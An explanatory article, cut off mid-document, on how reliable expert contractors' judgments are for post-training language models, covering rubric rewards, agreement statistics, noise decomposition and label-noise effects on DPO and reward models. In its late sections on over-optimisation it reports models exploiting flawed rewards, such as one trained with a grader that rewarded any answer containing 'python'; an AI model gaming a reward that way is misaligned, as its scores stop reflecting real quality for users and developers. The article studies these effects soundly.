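# How reliable are expert contractors as a source of judgments for training AI models?

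## What expert contractors judge and how their agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developer then shapes how it answers and acts through post-training, much of which relies on people's judgments about which answers are good. For questions in medicine, law, finance or physics, those people are now often expert contractors, professionals who produce or grade training material in their own field. They work by the hour or by the task, usually through a data company.

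A physician's rating of a model's answer is useful only to the extent that it reflects the answer itself. Part of the rating may reflect how strict the physician is, what she believes about the drug being discussed, or how late in the evening she read the answer. Researchers in medicine, psychology and education have long had tools for separating these influences from the quality of what is being rated, and the tools also apply to AI training, with a few pitfalls.

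### From a question to a reward

Data companies split the work among many people. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. On one project, hundreds of contractors wrote prompts, then an ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

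Take an invented item from medicine. A physician writes a question in the voice of a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and who has just received a prescription for the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Can she take both? (Developers sometimes want only questions that their current model gets wrong, so the physician may have to try several before one qualifies.) The physician then writes an ideal answer. The antibiotic slows the body's removal of warfarin, which raises the risk of bleeding, so the patient should speak to the prescriber or a pharmacist before the first dose. Last, she turns that answer into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights:

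| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Tells the patient to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist before the first dose | 4 |
| Names signs of bleeding to watch for | 2 |

A second expert reviews all this and may send it back. Then the model in training answers the question, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The grader can be a person, but the model produces far more answers than people can read, so developers commonly use a language model, called a model grader, to check the answers against the rubric.

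The marks then become a number. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score on that criterion, in the simplest case 1 for met and 0 for not met. Suppose the model explains the interaction correctly, lists the signs of bleeding, and adds that the patient may want to check with a doctor. Does that last remark meet the second criterion? A strict marker says no, and the reward is 7. A lenient marker says yes, and it is 11. One reading of half a sentence has moved the reward by more than a third of the maximum.

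Training then makes high-reward answers more likely. In the usual formulation the algorithm looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. A higher reward raises the objective by the same amount whether it comes from better medical answers or a lenient grader.

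### Comparing answers, writing rubrics, marking against them

Contractors make three quite different judgments along the way, and evidence about one does not automatically transfer to the others.

In a preference comparison, the contractor reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. The record shows only which answer was picked, not whether a physician, for example, preferred it for its accuracy or its bedside manner. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices, and the model learns to score new answers the way the contractors would have ranked them. Shan and Shao consider this opacity the method's main weakness, because the score is a single number and it is hard to tell why a given answer received it.

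Writing a rubric means deciding in advance what a good answer must contain and how much each part is worth. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likened it to designing the bar exam. The typical mistake is leaving something out. If a physician forgets to include the signs of bleeding as a criterion, markers can't disagree about it, but the omission will affect the reward for every answer the model gives to that prompt. Agreement between rubric writers is also hard to measure, because someone has to judge which items on two experts' lists amount to the same thing.

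Marking against a rubric, which means deciding whether an answer meets a given criterion, is the narrowest of the three tasks. It is also the easiest to study, because two people can answer the same yes-or-no question. The largest public collection of such marks in medicine comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with rubrics from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation, and at least half of the cases had only two markers.

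The person who applies a criterion often didn't write it and so must rely on its wording alone. Dzieza found that some contractors wrote rubrics, others graded the rubrics, and others used them to grade chatbot answers. Most didn't know which company's model they were helping to train.

### Why developers turned to professionals

The first chatbots learned from a more general workforce. Thousands of people hired by companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote examples of helpful replies and graded the models' attempts. According to Dzieza, this produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, and by early 2025 people in the industry had begun to worry about a plateau. The warfarin question shows why, since a layperson can tell that an answer is polite and clear but not whether it is dangerous.

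AI models could improve at writing software by trial and error, without anyone judging their work, because a computer can run code and check the result. Financial analysis and legal advice have no such test. As a substitute, AI companies collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to spell out what good work looks like.

In January 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Mercor, the most visible of the data companies, had hired 30,000 contractors the year before. Of these, 80% were in the United States, and Mercor paid an average of $86 an hour, or about $2 million a day in total. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to a workforce of 30,000, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per person per day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at January's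 average rate, so for most of these people it is probably a part-time job.

The larger figures in circulation count everyone registered with a company, not just those currently working. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Some experts work more closely with the developer. OpenAI, for example, built its ChatGPT Health service with 260 physicians, as Becker's reported in *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians* (2026).

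Pay for nominally similar work varies enormously. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* (2026), which a commercial job board compiles from public listings, gave these median advertised rates for 4 December 2026:

| Field | Lowest-paying platform, per hour | Highest-paying platform, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
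| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Advertised rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. The median across all kinds of AI training work was $50, according to the job board's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. What people earn also depends on how much work there is, and projects can stop without notice.

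"Expert" also has a loose meaning in this market. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan quotes a recruiting email he received for Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network. Members write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning. Someone in that role may be very able but lack the specialised knowledge that justified the move to professionals.

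### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures what people want it to measure. It is easy to mistake reliability for validity because reliability can be checked with only a second marker, while checking validity requires some independent access to the truth.

Suppose the model's answer to the warfarin patient is that the combination is safe if she takes the two pills several hours apart. This is wrong because the antibiotic affects how the liver breaks down warfarin, and a few hours make no difference to that. Spacing helps when one drug binds another in the gut. Two physicians who remember the spacing rule but not when it applies will both approve the answer. They will agree on every answer of this type and so look very reliable, but their judgments will train the model to give dangerous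 advice.

Ratings must be reliable to be highly valid, but even perfectly reliable ratings can have no validity. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, the correlation between a rating and the true quality of the thing rated cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. A reliability of 0.36 therefore caps that correlation at 0.6.

### Three measures of agreement

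Percent agreement is the obvious measure:

$$P_o=\frac{\text{answers that both raters mark the same way}}{\text{all answers that both raters mark}}$$

With more than two raters, one can count the pairs of raters who disagree instead. If $n$ physicians mark an answer, and $n_{\text{pass}}$ pass it and $n_{\text{fail}}$ fail it, the share of pairs that disagree is $2n_{\text{pass}}n_{\text{fail}}/(n(n-1))$. A three-to-two split among five physicians gives 0.6.

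The trouble with percent agreement is that raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if they have not read the answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of answers that the first and second rater pass. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

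Let two physicians each pass 80% of answers and agree on 78% of them. That sounds respectable. But two people passing 80% at random would both pass an answer 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%, and

$$\kappa=\frac{0.78-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.31$$

Out of 100 answers, both physicians pass 69, both fail 9, and they split on the other 22, with each physician failing 11 that the other passes. Each physician therefore fails 20 answers, and the other passes more than half of them, which is a problem if the goal is to find bad answers.

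Kappa also depends heavily on the pass rate. Had both physicians passed half of the answers and still agreed on 78%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.56. A low kappa can therefore mean careless raters or a set of answers so uniformly good that there was little to tell apart. Kappa is best read alongside the percent agreement and the pass rate, and two kappas from sets with very different pass rates are hard to compare. The adjectives researchers attach to kappa are even less helpful, because scales differ. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort rubric criteria into types and found 80% agreement, against 65% expected by chance. The resulting Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.43, which they called "moderate", following one common scale. The trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, which they also cite, used a scale on which 0.60 already counted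 as "very good".

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It starts from the total variation in the scores and asks what share comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

If differences between answers contribute a variance of 4, differences in the raters' strictness contribute 1, and everything else contributes 5, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 4/10, or 0.40. Some studies leave the raters' term out of the denominator, on the grounds that a uniformly strict rater still ranks the answers correctly. This gives 4/9, or 0.44, so it matters which version a study reports.

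Like kappa, the ICC depends on the material being rated. If the same raters are given answers that are all about equally good, $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ shrinks and the ICC falls, even though the raters are just as careful as before. Post-training often uses such batches, because it compares several answers from one model to the same prompt.

The term "ICC" can also be misleading, because some authors use it for the share of variance that comes from any given source. When Borgohain and Mariathas report a physician ICC of 2.4%, they mean that differences between physicians in overall strictness account for 2.4% of the variation. A low ICC is good in this usage.

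### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A single agreement figure does not reveal why raters differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), separate the average error that a group of judges shares, which they call bias, from the scatter of the judges around that average, which they call noise. In squared units the two add up:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}^2$$

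The two physicians who believed in spacing out the pills had bias and no noise. The scatter has three sources, whose variances also add up: level noise (some judges are stricter than others), pattern noise (judges respond differently to particular cases) and occasion noise (the same judge responds differently to the same case at different times). A different study design brings out each:

| Kind of noise | Example | What a study has to do |
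|---|---|---|
| Level | One physician demands explicit wording everywhere and fails more answers than her colleagues, whatever the subject | Have several physicians mark the same answers, or large random samples of them, and compare their pass rates |
| Pattern | A cardiologist is harsher than his colleagues about blood thinners and easier than they are about skin complaints | Have several physicians mark the same answers at least twice, and look for differences that persist |
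| Occasion | A physician fails an answer in the morning and passes the same answer late at night | Have one physician mark the same answer twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten it |

The distinction helps a developer choose how to reduce noise. A developer can correct for level noise by adjusting for each contractor's average. Reducing pattern noise requires more experts per answer. Occasion noise also shrinks with more marks, but it is the only kind a contractor might reduce alone, by rereading the answer when rested.

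Most studies have several raters mark each answer once, which isolates level noise but does not separate pattern noise from occasion noise. HealthBench is an example. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in its physicians' marks to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together. The last figure overstates the noise because their model has no term for the individual answer. When every physician rightly passes one answer and rightly fails another, the model counts that difference in the remainder, although it is not noise.

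Their figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians marking the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For pass-or-fail marks, the variance within a case is half the rate of disagreement, so about 0.11, against a total of 0.18. By this estimate, around 60% of the variance comes from physicians differing over the same case, and most of the other 40% comes from real differences between criteria and between answers. Differences in strictness account for very little of the 60%. The rest can't be split into settled minority opinions and marks that the same physician would have reversed the next day, because each physician marked a given case only once.

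## What a given rate of disagreement costs in training

A developer who knows only how often two experts disagree can estimate how often each is wrong and how many extra judgments would compensate for those errors. The calculation is short, but it relies on assumptions about the errors. The most important assumption, that experts make mistakes independently, is also the most likely to be false.

### From agreement to accuracy

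Suppose two experts each pick the better of two answers with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

At 71% agreement, a rate that studies of expert graders have in fact found, $p$ is about 0.82. Each expert gets roughly 18 comparisons in 100 wrong. (The equation has a second solution, 0.18, because two people who are nearly always wrong agree just as often. Agreement alone cannot rule that out.)

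Asking more people makes the majority judgment more reliable. The majority of three people is right when all three or exactly two of them are right, which has probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, or 0.92. With five people, the probability rises to 0.96.

All this assumes that each comparison has a true answer, that the experts are equally skilled, that the comparisons are equally hard and that errors are independent. Unequal skill turns out to matter little. For two experts with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$,

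$$(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)=2A-1$$

so 71% agreement also fits one expert who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 73% of the time. It even fits a perfect expert paired with one at 71%. The average accuracy of the pair stays between 0.82 and 0.86 throughout.

The same rate of disagreement does more damage when some comparisons are much harder than others. Suppose 42% of the comparisons are obvious and the other 58% are so hard that experts can only guess. Two experts will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 71%. But each expert is now right only 71% of the time, and a majority vote does no better however many experts take part, because on the hard comparisons it is still right only half the time.

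*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who are more likely to label a pair correctly when the two answers differ more in quality, on the grounds that this is more realistic than scattering errors evenly. Errors then do slightly less damage to training, because mislabeling two nearly equal answers does little harm.

### Averaging scores on a scale

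For scores on a scale, the matching result is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists, Charles Spearman and William Brown, published separately in 1910. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters leaves the variance from real differences between answers as it was and divides the variance from independent error by $k$. If a single rater's ICC is $r$, the reliability of the average is

$$R_k=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

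With $r=0.2$, three raters bring the reliability to 0.43 and five bring it to 0.56. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen raters, and reaching 0.9 takes thirty-six. Sixteen readings of one answer cost about $230, at ten minutes per reading and Mercor's January average of $86 an hour.

Real expert ratings can have an ICC as low as 0.2. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors. For correctness, the ICC was 0.204 for one psychiatrist and 0.434 for the average of three. The second figure matches the Spearman–Brown prediction by construction, because the ICC used for averages is algebraically that formula applied to the single-rater figure. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take ten psychiatrists for active listening, their most reliable factor, and 42 for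 how clearly the AI states its limits, their least reliable.

### Errors that experts share

Physicians read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, some of them out of date. Many may also share a weakness for long, confident answers. Let each expert's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

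$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The second term vanishes as $k$ grows, but the first does not depend on $k$, so an error variance of $\rho\sigma^2$ remains however many experts the developer hires. $k$ experts are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.25, sixteen experts are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones, and a thousand to just under four.

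This can be severe when language models are the judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading models together had about two effective votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Physicians from different schools and hospitals probably have less in common than nine language models, but their correlation is surely not zero.

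Shared errors also raise agreement, as with the two physicians who believed in spacing out the warfarin pills. Suppose all the experts make the same error on one comparison in ten and err independently on the rest. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones. In all three, any two experts agree 71% of the time.

| Where the disagreement comes from | One expert right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very many experts |
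|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally hard comparisons | 82% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| All experts wrong together on one comparison in ten, independent errors elsewhere | 72% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 42% obvious comparisons, 58% pure guesses | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The ICC has the same problem, because it counts anything the raters agree on as a real difference between answers. If scores have a total variance of 10, with 1.5 from quality, 0.5 from mistakes that all the raters share and 8 from each rater's own errors, the ICC is 0.2. Averaging the scores of 16 raters raises the reliability to 0.8, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, but quality accounts for only 60% of the variance in that average. Adding more raters can't raise that share above 75%.

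### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A developer wants to know which experts to trust but usually has no answer key to check them against. Medicine has the same problem when compiling patient records, and Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true responses.

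A small example shows why this is possible at all. Physicians A, B and C mark the same answers. A agrees with B on 68% of them and with C on 68%, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If the errors are independent, the physician who agrees with both colleagues more than they agree with each other must be the accurate one. The earlier formula for unequal skill makes this exact. Write $e=2p-1$ for a physician's edge over guessing. Each pair's agreement gives the product of two edges, here 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, so

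$$e_A=\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times0.36}{0.16}}=0.9$$

Physician A is right 95% of the time, and physicians B and C are each right 70% of the time. Two physicians would not have been enough to work this out, because their rate of agreement gives only one equation for two unknowns, the accuracy of each physician. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argued for using three observers for this reason, with three radiologists as its example.

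The Dawid–Skene method extends the idea to many experts, uneven workloads, and experts who make one kind of mistake more than another:

1. Guess the correct mark for every answer, usually by taking the majority's.
2. Treat the guesses as true and tabulate how each expert marked the good answers and the bad ones. The result is the expert's confusion matrix, which gives, for example, the probability that she passes a bad answer. Also record the overall share of good answers.
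3. Use these figures to recompute the probability that each answer is good.
4. Go back to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $\pi_t$ is the share of answers whose true mark is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the probability that expert $j$ gives mark $y$ when the truth is $t$, then

$$P(\text{truth}=t\mid\text{marks})\propto \pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$$

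Suppose half of all answers are good, and A fails an answer that B and C pass. The majority calls it good, but the formula gives a 78% chance that it is bad, because A's vote outweighs the other two combined.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference comparisons, with a third option for ties. They note that each round improves the fit, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. It also tends towards extreme estimates when there is little data. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that the original procedure often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. An expert with an estimated error rate of zero overrides everyone else. To prevent this, they start each expert with the equivalent of eight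 imaginary earlier ratings, 60% of them correct, which real data gradually outweigh.

No such fix exists for the model's two main assumptions. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), these are that annotators behave consistently and that their errors are independent given the true label. The cardiologist who is excellent on blood thinners and poor on skin complaints violates the first assumption, because the method gives him a single confusion matrix for both.

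If the second assumption fails, the estimates can rank the physicians in the wrong order. If A is still right 95% of the time and B and C 70%, but B and C had the same training and make mostly the same mistakes, they might agree with each other on 90% of answers. Each still agrees with A on 68%. The same calculation now puts A at 70% and B and C at 95%, so the two physicians who share errors are rated above the one who could have corrected them. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, examined how dependent errors distort the estimates for medical tests that have no gold standard.

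### How many labels random errors cost

Training does not need every label to be right, since a model learns from patterns across thousands of comparisons. Score each label +1 if it favours the better answer and −1 if it favours the worse. If experts flip labels at random at a rate $\varepsilon$, the average label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon$$

The 18% error rate from before reduces the signal to 0.64 of its full size without reducing the scatter of individual labels around it. Detecting the weaker signal therefore takes $1/0.64^2$, or about 2.4, times as many labels.

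Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound of this form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model first. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ adjustable parameters, the error of the trained model is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

To hold this steady as $\varepsilon$ rises, $n$ must grow with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes that flips are random and that the developer knows their rate.

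If two equally skilled experts err independently at rate $\varepsilon$ and agree with probability $A$, then $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ equals $2A-1$, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1/(2A-1)$. When each option wins about half the time, $2A-1$ is also Cohen's kappa, so the factor is one divided by kappa.

| Agreement between two experts | Error rate of each | Signal left | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
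|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 78% | 13% | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 71% | 18% | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 28% | 0.45 | 5 |
| 52% | 40% | 0.20 | 25 |

When errors are random, labeling new comparisons adds more information to training data than getting second opinions on the same ones. At 71% agreement, 2.4 single labels on different comparisons carry as much information as one perfect label. With majorities of three, it takes about 4.3 labels, because the second and third experts mostly confirm the first. So if new comparisons are cheap, the developer should have each expert label different ones. Second opinions are more useful in a test set, where the accuracy of each label matters more. Some duplicate labels are also needed to measure the rate of agreement.

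Under the same formula, shared errors do much more harm. If 80% of physicians approve of spacing out the warfarin pills, the flip rate on comparisons of that type is 0.8 and $1-2\varepsilon$ is −0.6, so the training signal favors the dangerous answer. More labels then only strengthen the model's preference for that answer.

### What simulations of noisy labels found

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found a milder effect than Jafari and colleagues attribute to it. Jafari and colleagues cite the study when they write that even low levels of random noise can drastically degrade reward models.

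Gao and colleagues had a large reward model compare pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter language model, and treated its preferences as the correct labels. They corrupted a chosen share of these labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and measured how often the reward model preferred the new model's answers to the old one's. Below 30% noise, corrupting another ten percentage points of the labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. The drop reached 20 to 30 points only above 40% noise, which is the source of the study's much-quoted figure of 30. Even at 45% noise, training still improved the model on balance.

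The formula predicts roughly this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% noise raises the number of labels needed from 1.6 to 2.8 times what it would be without noise, while going from 40% to 45% raises it from 25 to 100 times. The study also didn't include training reward models on the noisy labels, so its results can't show that noise ruins them.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on noisy labels, using four public datasets and base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most of the results were above 90%. Because guessing already scores 50%, the drop to 79% can be a larger loss than it appears. For example, if the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves 55%.

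More recently, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reported that corrupting 25% of labels lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.804. With every label corrupted, the model scored close to chance, not far below it, so the procedure must have replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. This is a milder form of corruption, because many of the random labels would have been right by luck.

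Shen and colleagues also found that as noise rises, the reward model's predicted probability that the better answer wins drifts towards 0.5 but usually stays above it. Accuracy holds up because it only measures whether the model ranks the better answer higher.

### Why hard optimisation selects for errors

Training a model is more demanding than ranking two answers because the model searches for the answers that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it, and a harder search puts more of both kinds among the top-scoring answers.

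Suppose a score's reliability is 0.2, so that error contributes four times as much variance as quality. A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and error are normally distributed, that answer scores on average 5.6 units above the mean, where a unit is one standard deviation of true quality. Only a fifth of that difference, 1.1 units, is quality, and the other 4.5 are error. Selecting with an error-free score would have produced an answer that was, on average, 2.5 units better than the mean.

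In this simple model, choosing from more answers never makes the result worse, but it does make the score overstate the result's quality by more. Real training can make the result worse, because it pushes the AI model towards answers unlike any the experts compared. The reward model has to extrapolate to score those answers, and its errors are likely to be largest there.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that in simulated control tasks with noisy preferences, reward models kept a high test accuracy while the behaviour trained on them deteriorated sharply. Some reward models with an accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than others with 0.985. For language models, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that label noise was the main contributor to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. Its simulated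 annotators flipped up to 35% of labels. When they flipped none, picking the best answer from larger and larger sets kept improving the results.

How hard a developer can safely push therefore depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality can be no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

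Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the limit on how far the trained model may diverge from the starting model. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, raising it further brings no improvement and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it fitted well with both noisy and clean labels.

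Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of labels, adding more raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 16% if $p$ is 1, and by 28% if $p$ is 0.01. For the same reason, random noise lowers the ceiling only slightly when there are many labels. If 300,000 labels with 18% errors are worth roughly 125,000 clean ones, the errors lower the ceiling by about 3% when $p$ is 1. But the law assumes that noisy labels still tend to favour the better answer, which isn't true when labellers share a mistake.

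### Training methods that tolerate noise

Developers can also change the training method to account for bad labels. *PORT* (2026) sorts recent proposals for DPO into three groups: label smoothing, which trains the model to be less than fully confident in each label; filtering, which discards suspect comparisons; and reweighting, which reduces their influence on training.

Chowdhury and colleagues take a more direct route. If $L$ is the usual training loss for a label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite label, their method minimises

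$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The $L'$ terms cancel when averaged over random flips, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given. This removes the distortion, but dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ magnifies the scatter, so the method still needs the extra labels. It also needs a value for $\varepsilon$, which in practice the developer finds by trial. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods which must estimate error rates can be brittle in reward modelling.

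Ordinary DPO treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues instead estimate each annotator's reliability with Dawid–Skene, then weight each comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree, so that an even split counts about half as much as a unanimous vote. They report better results than standard training. Gao and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise, but keeping the model closer to its starting point generally did not.

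These methods all use disagreement, low confidence, or a uniform flip rate to find bad labels. A mistake that every expert makes produces none of these signs. Huang and colleagues' scheme gives a unanimous wrong preference the largest weight.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they describe with automatic graders, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of a model's maths questions, and it still reached 72% on a standard test, against 76% with clean rewards. Another model, however, collapsed at 30% random noise. In a second experiment, a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that corrections for random noise did not help with wrong reference answers drawn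 from a model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. It describes noise in practice as often systematic and ambiguous, not purely random.

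## What repeat readings show about physicians and peer reviewers

Collecting more labels can make up for random errors but not for errors that experts share. Giving one case to several experts, or to one expert twice, shows how common random errors are. Detecting shared errors requires an outside check, such as what later happened to the patient. Researchers in medicine and scientific publishing have used both methods for decades, mostly to study judgments unrelated to AI.

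### Reading a slide again after nine months

The B-Path (Breast Pathology) study examined how American pathologists diagnose breast biopsies, using one slide from each of 240 biopsies. First, a panel of three internationally known specialists diagnosed every slide independently, then settled their differences in day-long meetings. Then 115 practising pathologists from eight states each read 60 of the slides, with no time limit. They chose from four diagnoses: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Their diagnoses matched the panel's in 75.3% of 6,900 readings.

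At least nine months later, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides a second time.

| Diagnosis | Matched the panel | Two pathologists agreed | One pathologist agreed with her earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

The last two columns make it possible to estimate occasion noise. When a pathologist disagrees with her own earlier reading, occasion noise is the only cause. When she disagrees with a colleague, level and pattern noise contribute as well. For yes-or-no judgments, rates of disagreement are proportional to these variances, so

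$$\frac{\text{disagreement with oneself}}{\text{disagreement with a colleague}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pattern}}+\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}$$

For atypia the ratio is 0.47/0.57, or 0.82. For the other three diagnoses it lies between 0.70 and 0.76. So roughly three-quarters of the noise came from pathologists who did not reproduce their own readings, and only a quarter from stable differences between them. (The estimate is rough. It counts any lasting change in a pathologist's standards over the nine months as occasion noise.)

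A second reading by the same person is more useful than it might seem. Averaging two independent readings by different pathologists halves the noise variance. For atypia, averaging two readings made months apart by one pathologist would cut it by about 41%.

The pathologists also had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. They matched the panel 79% of the time when they felt confident and 60% when they didn't. Experience mattered less. Those who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read 20 or more.

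The panel could be wrong too. When its three members diagnosed the slides independently, they agreed on only 180 of the 240. On 17 of the other 60, the participants' most common diagnosis differed from the one the panel settled on. There is also no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. The 75.3% therefore measures agreement with respected specialists, which may not be the same as accuracy.

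Other research on these lesions has found similar variation. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, includes 12 studies in which pathologists graded DCIS. The studies' kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, and most were below 0.60.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

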